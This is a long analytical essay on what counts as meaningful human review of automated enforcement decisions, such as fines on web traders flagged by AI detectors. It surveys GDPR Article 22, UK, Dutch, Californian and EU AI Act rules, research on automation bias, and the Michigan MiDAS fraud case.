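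Many businesses with a good case would not appeal. Suppose a shop receives a mistaken fine of £5,000 and has a 90% chance of overturning it, but would have to spend £6,000 on legal costs that it can't recover. Appealing would save it £4,500 on average, so the shop loses less by paying the fine. A settlement discount like the AA's makes paying even more attractive.

Even a successful appeal may correct only one case. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard Australian welfare appeals, ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt. The government did not challenge the ruling in a higher court, where a defeat would have been harder to ignore. It kept raising debts from averaged income for more than two and a half years.

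## What counts as meaningful review

A review is meaningful if the reviewer has the evidence, competence, time and authority to reach a different result from the software. A nominal review is a sign-off that could not change the result, or in practice never does. Both leave the same signature, so a regulator can't prove that it checked a flag just by showing that somebody approved it.

People use "human oversight" for both, and for other activities too. Suppose software flags a sole trader's web shop for a fake countdown timer, and the authority is considering a fine:

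| Activity | What happens | Can it stop a mistaken fine? |
|---|---|---|
| Checking before action | An official watches the recording and decides whether to go ahead | Yes |
| Deciding an appeal | An official looks at the case after the trader objects | It can cancel the fine, but only if the trader objects |
| Supervising the system | A manager measures the tool's error rate every month and can switch it off | It can prevent later mistakes, but probably not this one |
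| Merely signing | An official approves the fine without watching the recording | No |

Appeals and supervision are useful, but neither means that a person checked the fine before the trader received it. Most legal tests concern that check. They come mainly from data protection law, which protects sole traders but not limited companies, so authorities can use them only as a benchmark when fining companies.

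### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions "based solely on automated processing". Under European guidelines on the article, an authority can't avoid it just by adding a signature and saying that a person took part. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, quotes the guidelines' rules that an organisation can't escape Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement" and that oversight has to be more than "a token gesture". Under the guidelines, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

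The law firm Hogan Lovells lists three situations in which Article 22 permits a solely automated decision: a contract requires it, the law allows it, or the person has explicitly consented. A regulator that fines traders could realistically rely only on a law that allows such decisions, and that law must include safeguards. One safeguard can be a right to have a person review the case afterwards. This right makes an automated decision more acceptable, but the decision still counts as automated.

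In December 2023 the CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. A bank had refused someone a loan after getting a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time.

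The Court wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could not demand that SCHUFA explain the score, and the bank usually could not explain it. A similar gap could open if an authority bought risk scores for sole traders from a software company and fined everyone who scored above 80. Having an official sign each fine might not help, because the score could already count as the decision.

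The ruling does not define "strongly". An official who examines the evidence carefully will still agree with an accurate tool most of the time, so frequent agreement alone can't be enough to show that the official relies on it strongly. SCHUFA's score measured a person's reliability and passed from one organisation to another, so it is unclear whether the ruling's reasoning extends to a flag about a web page, or to software that an authority runs itself.

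### The Dutch guidance

The Dutch Data Protection Authority's final guidance, published in July 2025, covers people, technology and design, process, and governance. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, reviewers must consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use.

In the consultation draft, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that a decision could still count as solely automated if reviewers have no room to consider facts the algorithm missed. For example, an algorithm might treat an unusually large amount as a sign of fraud when somebody has misplaced a comma, or mark a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late on the day of a dentist's appointment. But the authority doesn't want reviewers to collect information without limit, because asking for more can itself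 burden the person.

Reviewers also need to feel able to disagree. In one of the draft's examples, an interviewer thinks a job applicant lacks leadership qualities, but software has given the applicant a 9 for leadership based on the cover letter. The interviewer may give way because a number is easier to defend than an impression. An official who considers a web page pushy but honest could give way to a flag with a 90% confidence score for the same reason. In another example, an insurance intermediary tells its reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. A target for the number of fines could put similar pressure on officials.

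In *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), the announcement of the final guidance, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says that time constraints or an unclear system can affect the outcome. It sets no minimum time per case. The guidance also leaves open what counts as a "decision" and when a decision affects someone significantly.

In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber just under €825 million for automated decisions that blocked drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French authority that worked on the case, says there was no human intervention. Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports that Uber plans to appeal and says its policies include human reviews.

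Because the authority found no human involvement, the case doesn't show how much would have been enough. Some of the blocks were temporary, so it does show that a temporary measure can be a decision. An enforcement agency that suspended a sole trader's shop while an official checked the flag might therefore be acting too early.

### The UK's 2025 law

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The words "in the taking" exclude a person who becomes involved only after an objection.

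The Act also loosened the legal limits on automated decisions. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes how a general prohibition with narrow exceptions gave way to a more permissive system based on safeguards. An organisation whose review is nominal may therefore still act lawfully in Britain if it tells people about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and have a person intervene. Stricter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

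The statute does not define "meaningful". The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, suggests five criteria in draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
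- take into account the data and factors on which the decision was based.

The reviewer has to meet these criteria for every decision. Occasional spot-checks are not sufficient, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. Designing the software or typing in the data doesn't count either. The ICO also wants organisations to record how the person took part. As an example of human involvement, it describes a manager who decides to warn an employee about lateness after reviewing data from the automated clocking-in system that flagged it.

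The ICO lists fines among the decisions with a legal effect, so a fine on a sole trader is clearly significant enough. It is less clear whether the software makes a "decision" at all. According to the draft, a system that only applies a simple rule that a person has set is not making its own decision, as when a shop's software rejects a type of payment card that the shop doesn't accept. An authority might argue that software that fines every site without a "reject" button is also only applying a simple rule. That argument seems weak where the software has to interpret the page, for example to judge whether "Continue without accepting" is a way to reject cookies.

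The UK has separate rules for the police and other bodies that process data for criminal law enforcement. Under section 50C of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, as amended, they can leave out the usual safeguards where necessary, for example to avoid obstructing an investigation. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement, whether or not the person objects. Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on whether a particular kind of human involvement counts as meaningful.

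### California's three conditions

California's privacy agency put its test directly into binding regulations. The law firm Faegre Drinker quotes the definition of human involvement, which has three parts. The reviewer must:

- know how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output, along with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision;
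- have the power to take the decision, or to alter it, in light of that analysis.

Another law firm, Kegler Brown, explains that if a business doesn't meet all three conditions, the regulations treat the technology as substantially replacing human decision-making. The business then has extra duties if it uses the technology for a significant decision, such as whether to give someone a job or a loan. Because a business can avoid these duties through proper human review, it has a reason to organise one, but also to exaggerate what its reviewers do.

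California's wording is stricter than the ICO's in one respect. The ICO says a reviewer should consider the data behind the decision, but California also requires the reviewer to analyse other relevant information. If the software processed only a product page and the shop has sent in its stock records, the Californian definition clearly covers the records. However, the Californian regulations apply to businesses, so they do not bind a public authority that fines websites.

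### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is mainly about how companies design high-risk AI systems. It requires that people be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to understand its abilities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking), and ignore or reverse a result. They must also be able to stop the system.

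Article 14 of the EU AI Act mostly concerns what people are able to do, so a system with a clear display and an override button could comply even if its users approve everything. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Even so, the Act has no general rule that a person must check every output.

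Article 14 is much stricter about remote biometric identification, in which software identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. Nobody may act on an identification unless it has been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons" with the necessary competence, training and authority. Two signatures on one person's analysis would not fit the word "separately", but the Act's preamble suggests that automatic logs of the two verifications could be enough proof.

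The two-person rule has a wide exception. It does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Governments are most likely to use the technology in these areas.

### What is in force in December 2026

The EU has been revising both the AI Act and the GDPR through "omnibus" laws, which amend several laws at once. It has finished revising the AI Act. The AI omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley, six days before most duties for high-risk systems were due to start. It postponed those duties by more than a year.

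The GDPR omnibus is still under negotiation. The European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early compromise text in the Council, which represents member governments, seems to have dropped the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and then had to negotiate with the Parliament.

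| Rule | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force in its original form |
| Dutch guidance | Final since July 2025, but not law |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D and the police version | Fully in force since 5 February 2026, for decisions from that date |
| ICO guidance | Still a draft |
| California's regulations | In force since January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to meet the duties on automated decisions |
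| AI Act, Article 14 | Applies from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those in products |

The AI Act's two-person rule is therefore not yet binding. Another part of the Act, which has applied since February 2025, covers police use of live facial recognition in public places. It forbids basing any decision with an adverse legal effect solely on the system's output.

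The ICO's position may still change. *AdTech 3.0* (ICO, 2026), published on 13 November, listed the ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. A final version could help organisations, because the ICO's draft impact assessment (2026) mentions evidence that they are applying the concept of meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

### The conditions that the tests share

All of the tests require competence and authority. They differ more on evidence and time:

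| Condition | EU guidelines on Article 22 | Dutch guidance | ICO's draft criteria | California | AI Act, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the evidence | All relevant data | All relevant factors | Data and factors behind the decision | The output and other relevant information | Ability to interpret the output |
| Competence | Yes | Yes | Yes, with training on the system's limits | Yes | Yes |
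| Time | Not mentioned | Workload and time pressure matter | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Authority to disagree | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Facts the system did not have | Implied by "all relevant data" | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes, if relevant | Not mentioned |

Most of the tests don't mention time, probably because lawmakers can't say in general how long a check should take. But the other conditions imply it. Someone who must "analyse" a recording needs enough time to watch it, and an official who can reject a flag but has no time to look for a reason will rarely use that power. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* describes an example from the EU's data protection supervisor in which advisers had the authority to override a system's classifications, but heavy workloads, poor training, unclear guidelines and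 pressure from their organisation often prevented them from intervening effectively.

In web enforcement, reviewers most need facts the system did not have when they check claims such as "only two left", because the page alone doesn't show whether such claims are true.

### Five cases

Each of the following officials reviews flags against sole traders, and flags that pass review lead to fines. The table assumes that the Californian rules and Article 14 apply, although they would not normally apply to such an authority.

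| The official... | EU guidelines on Article 22 | Dutch guidance | ICO's draft criteria | California | AI Act, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| approves 200 flags a day | Unclear | Probably fails | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| reads only the AI's summary | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Unclear |
| opens a page that has since changed | Probably fails | Probably fails | Fails | Probably fails | Unclear |
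| reviews only low-confidence flags | Fails for the rest | Fails for the rest | Fails for the rest | Fails for the rest | May pass |
| needs permission to disagree | Fails, unless the manager does the review | Same | Same | Same | Probably fails |

#### Approving 200 flags a day

In a working day of seven and a half hours, this official has two minutes and 15 seconds for each flag. That is enough time to see whether a box was pre-ticked, but not to follow a cancellation route through several pages, examine the shop's explanation and decide which legal provision applies. Whether the review is meaningful therefore depends on the type of flag, and none of the tests sets a daily maximum. The Dutch guidance is the least favourable to this official because it treats time pressure as a problem in itself.

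The approval rate can also help show whether review is meaningful. If the tool's precision is 88%, the best result in the data-broker study, about 24 of the 200 flags will be wrong on an average day, and an official who approves all 200 is almost certainly missing some of them. If the precision is 99%, there is about a 13% chance that all 200 are correct, assuming the errors are independent. One day without a rejection would therefore not prove much, but several months without one would be hard to explain by chance.

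#### Reading only the AI's summary

This official may have plenty of time and full authority, but can't tell whether the summary is accurate. If the summary describes a pre-ticked insurance box that never existed, the official will probably fine the trader for it. The review fails the Californian test because the official has not analysed other relevant information, such as the screenshots. It also fails the ICO's criteria because a summary is not the data the decision was based on.

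The same software produces both the flag and the summary, and the official has nothing to compare the summary's explanation with. This weakens any argument the authority could make that the summary explains the software's reasoning. The *SCHUFA* ruling adds another risk, because an official who relies on nothing else is drawing strongly on the software's output. The result is less certain under Article 14, because the official can override the system and the article does not expressly require anyone to open the underlying evidence.

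#### Opening a page that has since changed

An official who checks the trader's live site looks beyond the automated report, as the Dutch and Californian tests require, but the page may have changed since the software recorded it. If the software recorded a timer in March and the timer has gone when the official visits in May, the official may drop a real breach. Article 22 and similar rules offer no remedy for this error because it doesn't harm the trader.

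The trader could be wrongly fined if the page has become worse since the software flagged it. The software may have misread an honest timer in March, and the trader may have replaced it with a fake one in May. The official sees the fake timer and confirms the flag, so a fine for March would rest on evidence from May. The authority could open a case about May, but it would need a separate recording and would have to give the trader a chance to respond.

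None of the tests expressly requires the reviewer to look at the version of the page that the software processed. The ICO's test comes closest, because the reviewer must consider the data on which the decision was based. An official who compared the live page with the evidence record would satisfy every test on this point. If the authority had kept no record, even a careful official could not verify what was on the page in March.

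#### Reviewing only low-confidence flags

Suppose the software produces 1,000 flags and the official reviews the 200 with the lowest confidence scores. The other 800 lead to fines that nobody has checked. Even if 95% of those are correct, 40 traders will get a mistaken fine. The data protection tests apply to each decision separately, so even an excellent review of the 200 doesn't help the other 800 meet them. In the ICO's view, this approach has the same defect as spot-checking.

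If the review fails the test, the authority would need, in the EU, a law that permits the 800 automated fines and protects the traders. In the UK, data protection law might allow the fines with the required safeguards, but the authority would still need a legal power to impose them this way. Article 14 may allow selective checking because it concerns the ability to oversee the system. For remote biometric identification, however, two people would have to confirm every result, regardless of the software's confidence score.

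#### Needing a manager's permission to disagree

This official has the evidence, the skills and the time, but can't reject a flag on their own. The manager's review may pass the tests if the manager reads the official's reasons, looks at the evidence and is free to drop the case. But if the manager only checks whether the team has met its target, neither of them has done a meaningful review.

It is unclear whether two people can meet the conditions together when neither meets them alone. The Californian definition refers to a single reviewer who both analyses the information and has the authority to change the decision, and the ICO's criteria describe what "a human" should do. A court might accept an arrangement in which an investigator analyses the case and a superior decides, because many authorities already work this way. But the superior would need to know when the investigator disagrees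 with the report, and may never find out if the investigator needs permission even to record the disagreement.

The arrangement also makes it easier to approve a flag than to reject one, since only a rejection needs permission. The AI Act's two-person rule has the opposite effect, because both people must confirm the identification before anyone can act on it, and either can prevent the action by refusing.

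## Whether reviewers catch the errors

Rules that require a person to check every flag assume that the person will find the mistakes. The argument for review has five premises:

1. Automated reports contain errors that matter.
2. A reviewer can see those errors in the evidence.
3. Reviewers look at the evidence and overrule the software when it is wrong.
4. Reviewers do not add more errors than they remove.
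5. The improvement is worth the delay and the cost.

The first premise is true of the dark-pattern detectors with published error rates. In 10,000 checks at a base rate of 5%, Sun and colleagues' agent would raise 372 correct flags and 570 wrong ones, so an authority that fined every flagged business would be wrong 61% of the time. The other premises are harder to establish because they depend on how people behave.

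### Which errors a reviewer can see

In the experiment closest to checking a web page, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025, *Bias in the Loop*) asked 2,784 people in the United States to check greenhouse gas emissions figures taken from tables in company reports. Each screen showed a table, a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI," and the rules for a valid figure. Participants marked the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers wrote the statements by hand but copied the kinds of mistakes that LLMs had made in the same task. Four of the seven scored statements (57%) were wrong, close to the 61% in the example above.

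| Error in the statement | Share caught | Similar error in a report on a website |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelt figure, such as two digits confused | 82% | A misquoted price |
| Real figure from the wrong year or category | About 77% | A real price attributed to the wrong product |
| Figure that breaks the rules for what counts | 31% | A lawful design listed as a breach |

People caught most errors they could find by comparing two numbers, but missed most errors that required applying a definition. If reviewers caught 31% of the 570 wrong flags, 393 would remain. More than half of the fines would then be mistaken, even if the reviewers kept every correct flag.

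A consumer official should do better on the third type of error than people who had read three screens of instructions and spent about 48 seconds on each later table, although the official's rules are harder. Only four scored statements were wrong, so the percentages rest on very few examples. Since everyone saw an AI statement, the experiment can't show how many of the errors people would have made without one.

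Some errors are invisible to anyone who looks at one case at a time. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. Of these professionals, 460 had no AI, 474 had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had one that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

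The researchers warned the last group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate, but this group was still as likely to follow its advice as the others were to follow the fair AI. Professionals without AI had favoured women, while those with the discriminatory AI favoured men. The warning may have helped little because the man could well be the better candidate in any given pair, so no single recommendation looks discriminatory. An official who reviews flags one by one would find it just as hard to notice that a detector wrongly flags small shops twice as often as large ones.

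### Automation bias and its opposite

Even when an error is visible, a reviewer may accept the software's answer without checking it properly. This automation bias persists with new AI tools, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that it leads people to act on wrong advice and to miss problems that the tool did not point out. For example, an official might fine a shop over a false flag, or close a shop's file because the automated report missed a violation.

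Automation bias can be severe among experts. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. Their accuracy was about 80% but fell to between 20% and 45% when the suggestion was wrong. Experience reduced the effect without removing it. In another experiment, recruiters with a high-quality AI assessed CVs less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. An authority that buys a better detector could therefore issue as many mistaken fines as before, for example if the new tool makes half as many false flags but reviewers miss 40% of them instead of 20%.

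Other studies found no automation bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, asked people in the Netherlands to make employment decisions about school teachers. Participants received a prediction of each teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. Two experiments with 1,509 participants and a third with 1,345 civil servants did not find that people deferred more to the algorithm than to the expert.

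If an official follows wrong advice from a colleague just as often as from an algorithm, the comparison shows no automation bias, but the business still gets a mistaken fine. In the second experiment, people were also more willing to follow advice that matched a group stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in the Dutch childcare benefits system had made them more alert.

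The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment tended to ignore the AI. Even when it rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. People can distrust software in general and still adopt its biases, as these participants did.

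Several conditions affect which tendency is stronger:

- **Effort.** In half of Beck and colleagues' sample, anyone who rejected a figure had to enter the right one. These participants rejected fewer figures and let more errors through. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse (68%, against 66% for the others).
- **Attitude.** People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference, and neither did showing three wrong or three correct figures at the start.
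- **False alarms.** Too many of them can make people stop using a tool, as *Trusting the Tool* notes. An official who has dismissed 20 wrong flags in a row may dismiss a real breach.
- **Ease of checking.** Explanations can make people rely on AI too much, but they help when checking the answer is easier than doing the task from scratch.
- **Pressure.** Complex tasks and shortage of time can increase reliance on software, while having to answer to other people reduces it.

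*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reviews the earlier research behind the last point. Its own study gives the best evidence that officials can overrule software in real work. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect need an investigation. A technical fault had produced wrong scores for some families. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with their own information, including what the caller had said.

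These tasks differ in how much they resemble checking a flag against a web page:

| Study | What the reviewer compares | Closest task in web enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues | An AI statement with a table and written rules | Checking a flag against a screenshot |
| Mammogram experiment | An AI reading with an image | Judging whether a design misleads people |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | A risk score with a caller's account and records | Choosing which shops to investigate |
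| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc | A prediction with conflicting evidence about a teacher | Weighing a risk score against a shop's record |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | AI grades with the details of two applicants | Ranking shops by priority |

Only the emissions task gave people a source they could use to determine the correct answer, as a good evidence record lets a reviewer check whether a box was pre-ticked. The studies of predictions are more relevant to deciding whom to investigate than to confirming what a page displayed.

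### When reviewers add errors

Reviewers can reject correct flags as well as wrong ones. One of the software's figures in the emissions experiment was correct, but recognising this required knowing two ways to count emissions from electricity. Only 21% of participants accepted the figure.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination did better than both when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g =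 −0.54).

*AutoAnalysis* (2026), an October update from the same research group, covers far more results and has similar findings. Across 1,955 comparisons, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). If results follow a bell curve, the average result from people with AI is better than only about 36% of results from the stronger party alone.

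Results differed widely between the studies behind these averages. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the experiments in the first analysis dated from 2020 to 2023, and that those from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect. Human-AI combinations tended to perform worse in decision tasks and better in creating content. The result for decision tasks is more relevant here because reviewing a flag is a decision task.

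A competent reviewer can make a good tool worse. Suppose a reviewer removes 80% of the wrong flags and mistakenly drops 10% of the correct ones. From the list of 372 correct and 570 wrong flags, this reviewer would remove 456 mistakes and add 37. In a market with a base rate of 37%, the same software would raise 2,753 correct flags and 378 wrong ones. The reviewer would then remove 302 mistakes and add 275, so the error count would barely change. The reviewer adds more errors than they remove when there are more than eight correct flags for each wrong one, which is a precision above about 89%.

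But that calculation treats both errors as equally bad. If fining an innocent business is nine times as bad as letting a guilty one go, review does more good than harm until correct flags outnumber wrong ones by 72 to one, a precision of about 98.6%. Review can therefore be the right choice before a fine even if the fourth premise is false as a claim about accuracy. Most of the experiments measure accuracy, so they can't settle whether penalties should be reviewed first.

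### Michigan's fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, the US state of Michigan used software called MiDAS to accuse people of unemployment benefit fraud. Some findings came from the software alone, and others went to an investigator first. This seems to offer a comparison of automated and reviewed penalties in real enforcement, which the experiments lack.

The best-known figure is an error rate of 93%. It comes from the first part of a later review by the state. According to the Associated Press (2017), staff had re-examined 22,427 fully automated cases, overturned 20,965 and upheld 1,462. The final figures are in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

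| How the agency first decided | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The two figures for fully automated cases are compatible. If the final total includes the first 22,427 cases, about 74% of the remaining findings were wrong, which brings the average down to 85%. MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017) reports that the agency overturned 43,928 findings overall, or 70%.

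The comparison does not establish that investigators halved the error rate, because cases were not randomly assigned to the two groups. The agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) explains that the cases with staff involvement had also included contact with the claimant. Claimants' answers could have lowered the error rate regardless of the investigators' skill. Many people in the other group may never have seen the accusation. The Associated Press (2017) reported on a class action alleging that the software sent questions to online accounts that claimants did not check, then made findings against people who had not replied.

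The review also covered only cases that had ended in a fraud penalty, so it left out everyone the investigators had cleared. Without those cases, nobody can calculate how many of the software's mistakes the investigators caught. If 85% of the accusations in both groups were wrong at the start, the investigators would have had to clear about 86% of the innocent people to reach the published 44%, assuming they cleared no guilty ones. But if only 44% of the accusations that reached them were wrong, they may have caught none of the mistakes.

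A reversal does not prove innocence either. The agency was judging its own earlier work, and it left out 4,955 cases that had already gone through appeals. It said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. The software may have been right about those overpayments but wrong about intent, which is part of the legal assessment.

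The reasons for the reversals are more informative than the rates. By May 2017 the agency had re-examined 14,454 of the cases with staff involvement and reversed 47.5% of them. Its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of these reversals to averaging a claimant's wages over a whole quarter. This made people appear to have worked while they were claiming benefits, as annual averaging did in Australia's Robodebt scheme.

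Without the reversals due to averaging, the rate would have been about 13%. Investigators evidently let this error through thousands of times, probably because they accepted the same method as the software. In the 2017 review, the agency reversed such findings by default unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and many employers did not. This inflates the number somewhat, since some of those claimants may have worked while claiming.

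In January 2017 a federal judge stopped the state from collecting money in these cases until staff had reviewed and confirmed each one. By August the agency was refunding $20.8 million. A further $20 million settlement followed in 2024, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024), nearly nine years after the state stopped using the software to decide cases.

### What a second reviewer adds

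An authority could try to catch more errors by having a second reviewer check every flag that the first one approves. In the earlier example, there were 372 correct flags and 570 wrong ones. If the first reviewer removes 80% of the wrong flags and 10% of the correct ones, 114 wrong flags and about 335 correct ones remain, so 25% of the remaining flags are wrong. If the second reviewer has the same error rates and makes mistakes independently of the first, about 23 wrong flags and 301 correct ones remain, and the wrong share falls to 7%.

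Independence is a strong assumption. If the first reviewer missed a wrong flag through inattention, a second reviewer could catch it. But if the screenshot cuts off the line that explains a fee, both reviewers will probably think the shop hid it. Suppose gaps like this in the evidence record make 57 of the 570 wrong flags, or one in ten, look correct to everybody. To remove 456 wrong flags, the first reviewer must have caught eight-ninths of the 513 that were detectable. An equally good second reviewer would catch eight-ninths of the 57 detectable ones that are left, but none of the 57 that look correct.

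| Reviewers | Wrong flags left | Correct flags left | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 570 | 372 | 61% |
| One | 114 | 335 | 25% |
| Two, independent | 23 | 301 | 7% |
| Two, with the same gap in the evidence | 63 | 301 | 17% |
| Three, with the same gap in the evidence | 58 | 271 | 18% |

Adding a third reviewer who lacks the same evidence as the first two makes the list slightly worse, because almost all the remaining wrong flags can't be detected from the evidence they have, and each new reviewer drops another tenth of the correct ones. In Michigan, more investigators with the same quarterly wage totals would have repeated the mistake, but one investigator with a claimant's payslips could have found it.

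Two reviewers can also make the same mistake because the same opinion influenced them, rather than because they lack the same evidence. Their mistakes are likely to coincide more often if the second reviewer has read the same AI summary as the first or knows that the first approved the flag. The second reviewer needs different information or a judgement formed separately, and some review practices try to provide one or the other.

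### Delay, cost and the case for more automation

The cost of preventing one mistaken fine depends on how many of the flags are wrong. Suppose each check takes 15 minutes and catches 80% of the wrong flags:

| Precision of the flags | Checks per mistaken fine prevented | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| 39% | 2 | 31 minutes |
| 88% | 10 | 2 hours 35 minutes |
| 99% | 125 | 31 hours |

At 39%, review takes little work. At 99%, 31 hours of work may seem excessive to prevent a fine of a few hundred pounds, but it would be trivial to prevent one like the AA's £4.2 million. Review also delays action, and a fake timer continues to mislead shoppers while an official examines it.

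However, most flags never lead to a fine because authorities can pursue relatively few cases, as Rossi and Parkin found. An authority that checks only the flags it plans to act on needs far fewer checks than one that reviews every flag, and it would have to investigate those cases anyway. The fifth premise therefore usually holds for fines.

The case for relying more on automation is strongest before that stage. Björn Fastabend, who heads a data unit at the German financial regulator BaFin, wants AI to analyse every company filing as it arrives. *AI on autopilot?* (2026), from XBRL, the organisation behind a data standard for such filings, summarises his proposal. Machine learning would find statistically unusual figures, and an LLM would explain why they matter. Supervisors would receive the results even if they avoid new tools. Fastabend still wants people to make the decisions, and he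 wants a fully traceable record behind any finding that leads to action.

A more radical proposal would remove the person where the software is more accurate. The meta-analyses give this some support, because people tend to make the results worse when they work with an AI that is better than they are. As models improve, AI will be better than people at more tasks. But the software has to be better at the whole job, including finding out what the page doesn't show, and the authority needs evidence of that from its own market. Software could also be more accurate on average because it catches more breaches, even though it causes more innocent businesses to be fined.

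Fastabend suggests that a second "fact-check AI" could catch hallucinated false positives, but such a check can itself catch few errors. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) planted 145 errors in research papers and collected nearly 10,000 reviews from two models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large. When simply asked for a review, both models found only a small fraction of the errors, and giving them the papers' figures made detection worse. Adding one sentence that told them to verify the content roughly doubled the number they found. Both models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, so the detection rates are probably out of date. The effect of the instruction is still a reason to test a fact-checker with known errors before relying on it.

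### Green's objection

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that oversight rules can do harm even when officials follow them. Green examined 41 policies and found two flaws. The first is that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies require. The second is that the policies, by promising that a person will catch the mistakes, make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial software without dealing with its faults. When something goes wrong, the blame can fall on the official who signed off rather than on the agency that chose the software.

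If Green is right, requiring human review may lead to more mistaken penalties than not requiring it. Suppose an authority would never fine shops based only on a tool with a precision of 39%, but agrees to do so if an official checks each flag. If the official removes 80% of the wrong flags and 10% of the correct ones, about a quarter of the fines are still mistaken, and the authority would not have issued any of them without the review requirement.

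The EU Court of Justice's ruling on passenger data resembles what Green describes. The Court accepted software that was wrong about at least five in six of the people it identified, largely because officials would check the results. *Regulating algorithmic discrimination through adjudication* (2023) criticises the judges for overlooking automation bias in those checks.

Yet the same figures are also evidence against Green, because they show that reviewers rejected at least five out of six results rather than rubber-stamping them. Nobody measured whether the reviewers were right, but they clearly felt able to disagree. The hotline staff in Allegheny County did too, and the evidence there is better because the researchers knew which scores were wrong.

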